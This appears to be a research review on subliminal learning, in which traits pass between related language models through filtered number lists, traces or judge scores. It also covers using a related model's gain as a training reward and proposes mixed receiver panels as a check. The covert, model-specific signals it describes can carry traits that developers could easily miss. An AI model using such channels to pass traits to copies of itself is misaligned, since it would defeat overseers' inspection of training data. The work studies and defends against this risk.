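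The disagreement over whether only relatives can learn these traits therefore comes partly from differences in what the student trains on. Prose and full lists of probabilities can carry hints with an ordinary meaning, which count as genuine content because unrelated models benefit from them too. Filtered numbers carry little besides the model-specific signal, and copies of the teacher have a very large advantage in learning from them.

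The hidden signal in number lists depends more on how often each number appears in some models than in others. Tang and colleagues replaced each number from a teacher with a random draw that preserved only how common each number was. These scrambled lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier experiments with GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma found that shuffling the numbers destroyed most of the effect. A simple change in frequencies is probably easier for a model that isn't a copy of the teacher to pick up than a pattern in the order, which may be one reason small Pythia models influence each other at all.

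### Is it a product of one training method?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute than updating all the weights. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each weight matrix. The correction's *rank* is the number of independent directions it can use. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, weak at very low and high ranks, and absent when they fine-tuned all the weights.

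They also found that the trait depended on the system prompt. In one case, a student was trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT. Under that same prompt, it named the wolf as its favourite animal 98% of the time. Under Qwen's usual prompt, it did so about 1% of the time, below the untrained model's 9%.

Feng and colleagues replied that transfer peaked at the middle ranks because every rank used the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was highest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 sequences, a student with a rank of 1 named the cat 87% of the time, and one with all its weights fine-tuned did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

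Researchers also disagreed about optimizers, the rules that turn errors into weight changes. Blank and colleagues found transfer only with optimizers that scale the step for each weight separately. Feng and colleagues got it with plain gradient descent, which uses one scale for all the weights, when they used 100,000 different sequences and a much higher learning rate. Tang and colleagues combined plain gradient descent with full fine-tuning and still saw transfer in Pythia. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the teacher gets its bias from a trained vector instead of an instruction. When Feng and colleagues repeated that setup, full fine-tuning worked with only 10,000 sequences.

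These results are enough to reject the claim that LoRA is necessary, but Nief and colleagues are right that the effect is fragile. Feng and colleagues chose each learning rate to maximize transfer. When they instead chose the rate at which the model best predicted new number sequences, as a developer might, the preference for cats still transferred at low ranks, but the preferences for owls and dogs barely did.

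The training method mainly affects how easily a family effect can be detected. A failed transfer to an unrelated student is weak evidence for a family advantage if the same method also fails on a copy of the teacher. The Qwen and OLMo results don't have this problem, because Blank and colleagues' method worked for both models when the teacher and student were the same model.

### Why a relative can read what others can't

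A covert message keyed to a model's probabilities consists of small departures from what that model would normally write, so a reader needs to know what is normal to detect it. Suppose a model normally begins a list with an odd number 50% of the time, and some trait raises this to 55%. A reader that can reproduce the model's probabilities will detect five points too many odd numbers, but one that expects 60% will detect five points too few and misinterpret the signal.

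The reader must also be able to interpret a shift in the output. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that, in training, the teacher and student need the same internal structures linking a bias to that shift, so that the student can trace the shift back to the same bias.

Blank and colleagues' measurements fit this account. For ten traits, they added a model's own vector for the trait to its internal states and checked whether it became better at predicting text from a teacher with that trait. The vectors helped a model predict numbers from a teacher built on the same model, but OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. They also tested two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one for ordinary chat and one for long reasoning. Each version's vectors helped it predict the other's numbers, though less than when the teacher was built on the same version. Two models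 descended from the same base model can evidently stay similar enough to share some of these signals.

The signal can be quite strong for a reader that compares the numbers' probability with and without the teacher's instruction. Without a system prompt, Qwen2.5-7B gave the cat-loving teacher's numbers an average log-probability of −0.727 per token. With the instruction about cats, the average was 0.141 higher. Over 30 tokens the difference adds up to 4.2, which makes a typical list about 70 times as probable with the instruction as without it. Some of this increase may come from having any system prompt, rather than from the mention of cats. The same calculation wouldn't work with probabilities from a model outside the family.

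### Training on a text and reading it

Training changed the weights of every student in these experiments, whereas most usefulness scores involve only reading. The theorem doesn't cover reading, because its conclusion is about a step in weight space and reading doesn't change a model's weights.

The limited evidence suggests that reading is much weaker than training. Cloud and colleagues couldn't reliably detect the traits by putting examples in a model's prompt. A model may be able to compute that a list of numbers is more probable given a love of cats, but nothing makes it do so when it only reads the list. Written instructions also failed to reproduce the letter-counting skill. The best system prompt that Dubiński and colleagues tried reached 29.8%, only 2.5 points above the unprompted model and far below the student's 59.8%.

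Most of the relatives in the reading experiments also don't share starting weights. The Qwen receiver that gained an extra 3.7 points on GPQA from Qwen reasoning traces, for example, didn't share them with any of the producers. Hidden signals are unlikely to explain that gain, since little passed between sizes of Qwen2.5 even with training. They would be more of a concern if the producer and receiver were fine-tuned versions of the same network, or if a developer trained a model on a relative's score, which, unlike reading, changes the weights.

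The letter-counting experiment could be adapted to measure the effect of reading directly. Researchers could put a few dozen of the Qwen teacher's filtered answers into the prompt of an untrained Qwen3.6 model, ask it to count letters, and compare its accuracy with its accuracy after reading the original model's answers to the same instructions. They could then repeat the comparison with Nemotron as the reader, and run both comparisons again with a Nemotron teacher, to test every pairing of teacher and reader. If a teacher's answers helped only the untrained copy of its own model, a hidden signal would have raised a usefulness score without training.

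## Using a related model's gain as a training reward

A weaker producer outscores a stronger one on a related receiver when its family advantage is larger than the difference in content quality. Suppose producer X's messages add 14 points for X's relatives and 12 for every other receiver, while producer Y's messages add 13 for everyone. X scores higher if the receiver is one of its relatives, even though Y's messages help all other receivers more.

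If a fraction $s$ of a panel's receivers are related to X, X averages $12 + 2s$ points, so Y scores higher when fewer than half of the receivers are related to X.

Comparing many producers doesn't remove the problem. Suppose candidates' scores vary with a standard deviation of 4 points because of their content and 2 points because of their pairing with one receiver, and the two effects are independent and roughly normal. On average, pairing then accounts for 2²/(4² + 2²), or 20%, of the winner's lead over the average candidate. Adding candidates increases the lead and the pairing effect in proportion, so the share stays at 20%.

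### What training can exploit

Training repeats this kind of choice thousands of times, but between texts from a single producer. A common method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), in which the producer writes several attempts at each question. GRPO converts the reward $r_i$ of each attempt into

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

and makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely.

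A family advantage that is the same for every attempt has no effect on this formula, because it raises the mean by the same amount. Training can exploit only the part that varies between attempts. Suppose half of a producer's attempts contain a phrase that gives relatives 6 extra points, and the other half use wording that loses them 2 points. The average family advantage is 2 points, but training could raise it to 6 by teaching the producer to use the phrase every time.

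### Rewarding a trace that another model can finish

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, trained a producer on something very close to a usefulness score. Each round of training works like this:

1. The producer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes eight solutions to a problem.
2. The training program cuts each solution at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length.
3. A receiver, whose weights stay fixed, continues once from the cut.
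4. The solution earns 1 point if the receiver's final answer is correct and 0.1 if the producer's own answer is correct, plus a reward for proper format.

The reward leaves out the receiver's unaided accuracy, which is the same for all eight attempts and would cancel in GRPO anyway.

Lee and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers and proper format. On 500 competition problems, ordinary training raised the producer's accuracy from 71.0% to 76.2%, and the transfer reward raised it to 77.0%. (Another table in the paper gives 76.8% for ordinary training, which would leave almost no difference.)

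The benefit was clearer when the producer answered each problem 64 times and the researchers graded its most common answer. Accuracy was 84.2% with the transfer reward and 82.2% with ordinary training. The abstract gives the 64-answer improvement as 3.6 points, but that is the figure for 16 answers. With a Llama producer and a Llama receiver, the transfer reward improved the 64-answer result by 3.6 points but lowered average accuracy by 5 points.

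These figures show how well the producer solves problems, not how much its traces help other models. Lee and colleagues also measured this help, and the receiver finished more traces correctly after transfer training than after ordinary training. However, the receiver was Qwen2.5-3B, which had also supplied the rewards, so the improvement could come partly from habits that suit only that model or its family.

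The researchers also repeated the training with other receivers, including one from another family, Llama-3.2-3B:

| Receiver used in training | Average accuracy | Most common of 16 answers | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 80.2% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.0% | 81.2% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.6% | 82.4% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.0% | 83.8% | 84.2% |

The Qwen producer learned less from the Llama receiver than from either relative, and its average accuracy ended up lower than with no receiver at all. A relative may give a better training signal because it can continue the producer's unfinished reasoning more easily. But Llama-3.2-3B may also just be worse at mathematics. If a receiver fails on all eight attempts, they all get the same transfer reward, so the producer learns nothing from the receiver about which attempt was better. Lee and colleagues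 don't report how well the receivers do alone. They also don't report repeated training runs, so some of the difference could be chance.

One more run would complete a crossed design. The Llama producer reached 45.0% with the Llama receiver, and the missing run would train it with Qwen2.5-3B. If that run scored $x$, the family advantage in training would be

$$\frac{(77.0 + 45.0) - (74.0 + x)}{2}$$

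which is positive if $x$ is below 48.0.

### Rewarding explanations that a student finds predictable

Some rewards favour familiar text by design. In the method of Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, a teacher model receives a problem together with its solution and writes an explanation connecting them. The reward comes from a student model's probabilities. Leaving out small terms for the worst individual tokens, it is

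$$\text{reward} = \overline{\log P}(\text{solution} \mid \text{question, explanation}) - 3\,\overline{D}$$

where the bars mean averages over tokens. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's predictions for the explanation are from the teacher's. It is zero when they are identical.

The log-probability is high when the explanation makes the solution predictable, but a teacher could achieve that by copying the solution into the explanation. The divergence discourages copying because the student, given only the question, would assign the copied text a low probability.

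It also penalises wording that is merely unfamiliar. Suppose two possible next words are equally clear to a reader, and the teacher gives each a probability of 0.5. If the student gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence at that point is 0.51, whereas a student that matched the teacher's probabilities would have a divergence of zero.

Cetin and colleagues found an example of this in DeepSeek-R1 traces that scored much worse than their teacher's explanations. Those traces often relied on tools such as a calculator, which is reasonable to penalise. They also contained humorous asides that the researchers thought were probably peculiar to DeepSeek's training data.

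The experiments provide no evidence about students from other families, because the teacher, the student that supplied the rewards, and the students later trained on the explanations were all Qwen2.5 models. A 32B student averaged 73.2% on three benchmarks after training on the 7B teacher's explanations, compared with 71.5% after training on R1 traces for the same problems. The explanations evidently work for a Qwen2.5 model with different weights. But R1 differs from the 7B teacher in both its family and how it learned to write, so the higher score can't be attributed to family. Training a Llama student on both sets would show whether the advantage holds outside Qwen.

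An earlier experiment suggests that training a model against a relative can produce text that readers outside the model family understand. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a large "prover" from the GPT-4 family for solutions to arithmetic problems that a much smaller verifier from the same family found convincing. In some runs the prover had to write convincing *wrong* solutions, which the verifier then learned to catch. During training, people working under a time limit became better at judging the prover's honest solutions. Humans share no weights or tokenizer with GPT-4, so the prover must have learned more than habits specific to its family.

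This worked less well when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover was highly accurate, but its solutions were hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself, although they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

### Traits that pass through a judge's scores

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether subliminal learning can happen through scores alone. The student, Llama-3.2-1B or Qwen3-1.7B, writes lists of invented words or of numbers like 4.27. The judge is a copy of the student's original model, given a preference for one animal by a system prompt or fine-tuning. Each list's score is the log-probability the judge assigns to it. The student trains on these scores with GRPO for 80 steps and never sees any text from the judge.

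Each run has a twin with the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that prefers a different animal. Comparing the twins removes the effect of anything both judges reward equally. Training can change how strongly each twin favours one animal's name over the other's. The measure of transfer, $S$, is half the difference between the twins' changes.

There were 48 experiments, one for each combination of two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. In two of them, the untrained student wrote too few valid lists. Kim and Choi established transfer in 18 of the other 46, always towards the judge's animal. For 17 of those 18, they limited the expected share of false positives to 5%.

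The effects were small. In the 18 successful experiments, the relative odds of the two names differed between twins by about 2% to 18%. The researchers also sampled answers in twelve experiments. The choice of animal shifted in two of them, but neither shift was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

To find which part of the reward mattered, Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges and trained on

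$$r = c + \alpha s$$

where $c$ is the average of the two scores and $s$ is half their difference. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the original reward, and setting it to 0 removes everything the judges disagree about. They tried this in two experiments with eight pairs of twins each. With $\alpha = 0$, $S$ fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one experiment and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other. The students still changed about as much overall and wrote equally valid lists.

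With $\alpha = 0$, both twins train on the same reward, so transfer had to disappear apart from noise. The more informative result is that $s$ made up only a few percent of the reward's variance, so a developer who looked at the reward as a whole could easily miss it. Doubling $s$ didn't reliably increase transfer in either experiment.

Transfer also depended on how the prompt described the preference:

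- In six experiments, a judge told "You love" an animal passed on the preference in five. A judge told "You *hate*" the animal still moved the student towards it in three, and one told only that it had read about the animal did so in two.
- One experiment moved the student *away* from the judge's animal, but not when the researchers used either of two other sentences expressing the same preference.
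- When both judges' prompts named both animals and only "like" and "dislike" changed places, the trait's mark on the scores shrank to a fifth or less.

Much of the signal therefore comes from the animal's name being in the prompt, not from the judge's attitude. For example, judges that scored invented words favoured lists that shared letters with their animal's name.

Changing the judge to a different model weakened the effect. None of the 46 experiments met the criterion when the judge came from the other family, nor did any of 16 tests with 8B judges, half of which came from the student's own family. The other-family comparisons had only eight pairs of twins per experiment, so each could reliably detect only an effect of about one standard deviation or more. But pooled over all 46 experiments, transfer was clearly stronger when the judge was a copy of the student. This is good evidence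 for a channel between copies of a model, but not for one that extends to all its relatives.

Kim and Choi repeated the method with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. After 80 steps, they established transfer in six of twelve experiments, but in two of those six the student moved away from the judge's preference. The student's likely answers about itself shifted by one percentage point at most.

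It is an open question whether a usefulness reward would carry traits in this way. A receiver's answer is only right or wrong, so a hidden pattern would have to change whether the receiver succeeds to affect the reward, whereas a log-probability can change with any token in the text. *Beyond Correctness* also pairs models of different sizes. Cetin and colleagues' method is closer to the risky case because its reward uses log-probabilities and its teacher and scoring student both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They didn't test whether the teacher acquired any of the student's traits.

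### Measuring whether training enlarges the family advantage

None of these studies tests whether training on a relative's gain enlarges the family advantage. A basic test would be to train a producer using the gain of a receiver from its own family as the reward, then compare its usefulness to other receivers, related and unrelated, before and after training. If the gain grew by 8 points for relatives and 5 for unrelated receivers, 3 points of the growth would not have transferred outside the family. The test has to exclude the receiver used for the reward, or the result would include tuning to that one model.

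Those 3 points might still have nothing to do with the *producer's* family. Training against a Llama receiver could suit a text to Llama models whichever model wrote it, as prompt tuning does. To separate the two, researchers could take one producer from each of two families and run the training twice from the same starting point:

| | Family advantage, $F$ |
|---|---|
| Before training | 2 points |
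| After training each producer against its own family | 5 points |
| After training each producer against the other family | 1 point |

In this invented example, $F$ rises by 3 points in one version and falls by 1 in the other. Ordinary tuning to the receiver's family alone would make the rise and the fall the same size, so the 2-point difference suggests that the models' relatedness has an additional effect.

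The test would need many questions and several training runs. Detecting a 2-point change in $F$ takes about 9,800 questions per cell if all answers are independent, twice as many as detecting a 2-point $F$, because a change compares two separate estimates. Several training runs are needed because each run may produce different wording. A smaller first step would be to give the traces from *Beyond Correctness* to an unrelated receiver before and after training.

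### Mixed panels of receivers

The obvious remedy is to average the reward over receivers from several families. If only one receiver in four is related to the producer, wording that helps only relatives gets a quarter of the reward it would get from that receiver alone, while content that helps every receiver keeps its full reward. A developer could also leave the producer's relatives out of the panel, but the Llama result above is a reason to check whether unrelated receivers train the producer as well as related ones do.

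Lee and colleagues report that one 3B receiver added 66.5 units of computation to the 927.5 that a step of ordinary training needs, or about 7%. Four such receivers would add roughly 29%, and larger ones would add more. With the single Qwen receiver, 40 steps matched the accuracy of 100 steps of ordinary training. If a panel of four worked as well, those 40 steps would need about half as much computation as the 100 ordinary ones. The developer would also have to keep four receivers in memory.

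Using one randomly chosen receiver per question would keep the added computation near 7%, but all eight attempts at a question must go to the same receiver. Otherwise GRPO would reward some attempts merely because their receiver was more capable.

Averaging works less well if the receivers differ greatly in ability. If a receiver nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, its results hardly change from one attempt to another, so differences in reward come mostly from the other receivers. If only the relative has a moderate success rate, those differences can depend almost entirely on the relative, even in a panel of four. Developers can check for this by measuring how much each receiver's results vary between attempts at the same question.

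It is also unclear how well a panel would stop hidden traits from transferring. Kim and Choi removed the difference between judges, but they didn't test reducing it to a quarter. Doubling the difference had no reliable effect on transfer, so reducing it might not shrink transfer in proportion either. Excluding copies of the producer from the panel is probably safer than outvoting them.

None of these studies trained on a mixed panel, so its benefits are still only predicted. A developer who tries one should reserve at least one model family for testing. If the gain rises for the panel but not for the reserved family, the producer has learned to suit the panel.
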